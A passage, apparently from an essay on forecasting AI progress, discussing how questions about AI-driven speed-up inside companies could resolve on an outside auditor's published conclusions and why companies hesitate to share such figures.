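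A question can still resolve on an outside auditor's published conclusion if its rules name the auditor and the auditor is allowed to disclose whether redactions affected the result. METR was allowed to do this. Forecasters would have to trust the auditor's judgement, but not the company's summary of its own data.

Sarma and colleagues add that no AI company wants to be the first to share such figures while its competitors keep theirs private. They suggest common measures that companies agree on or governments help to arrange. Without something like this, questions about speed-up inside AI companies will depend on voluntary access. The draft on most programming doesn't have that problem, since anyone can buy the AI systems and the tasks come from ordinary employers.
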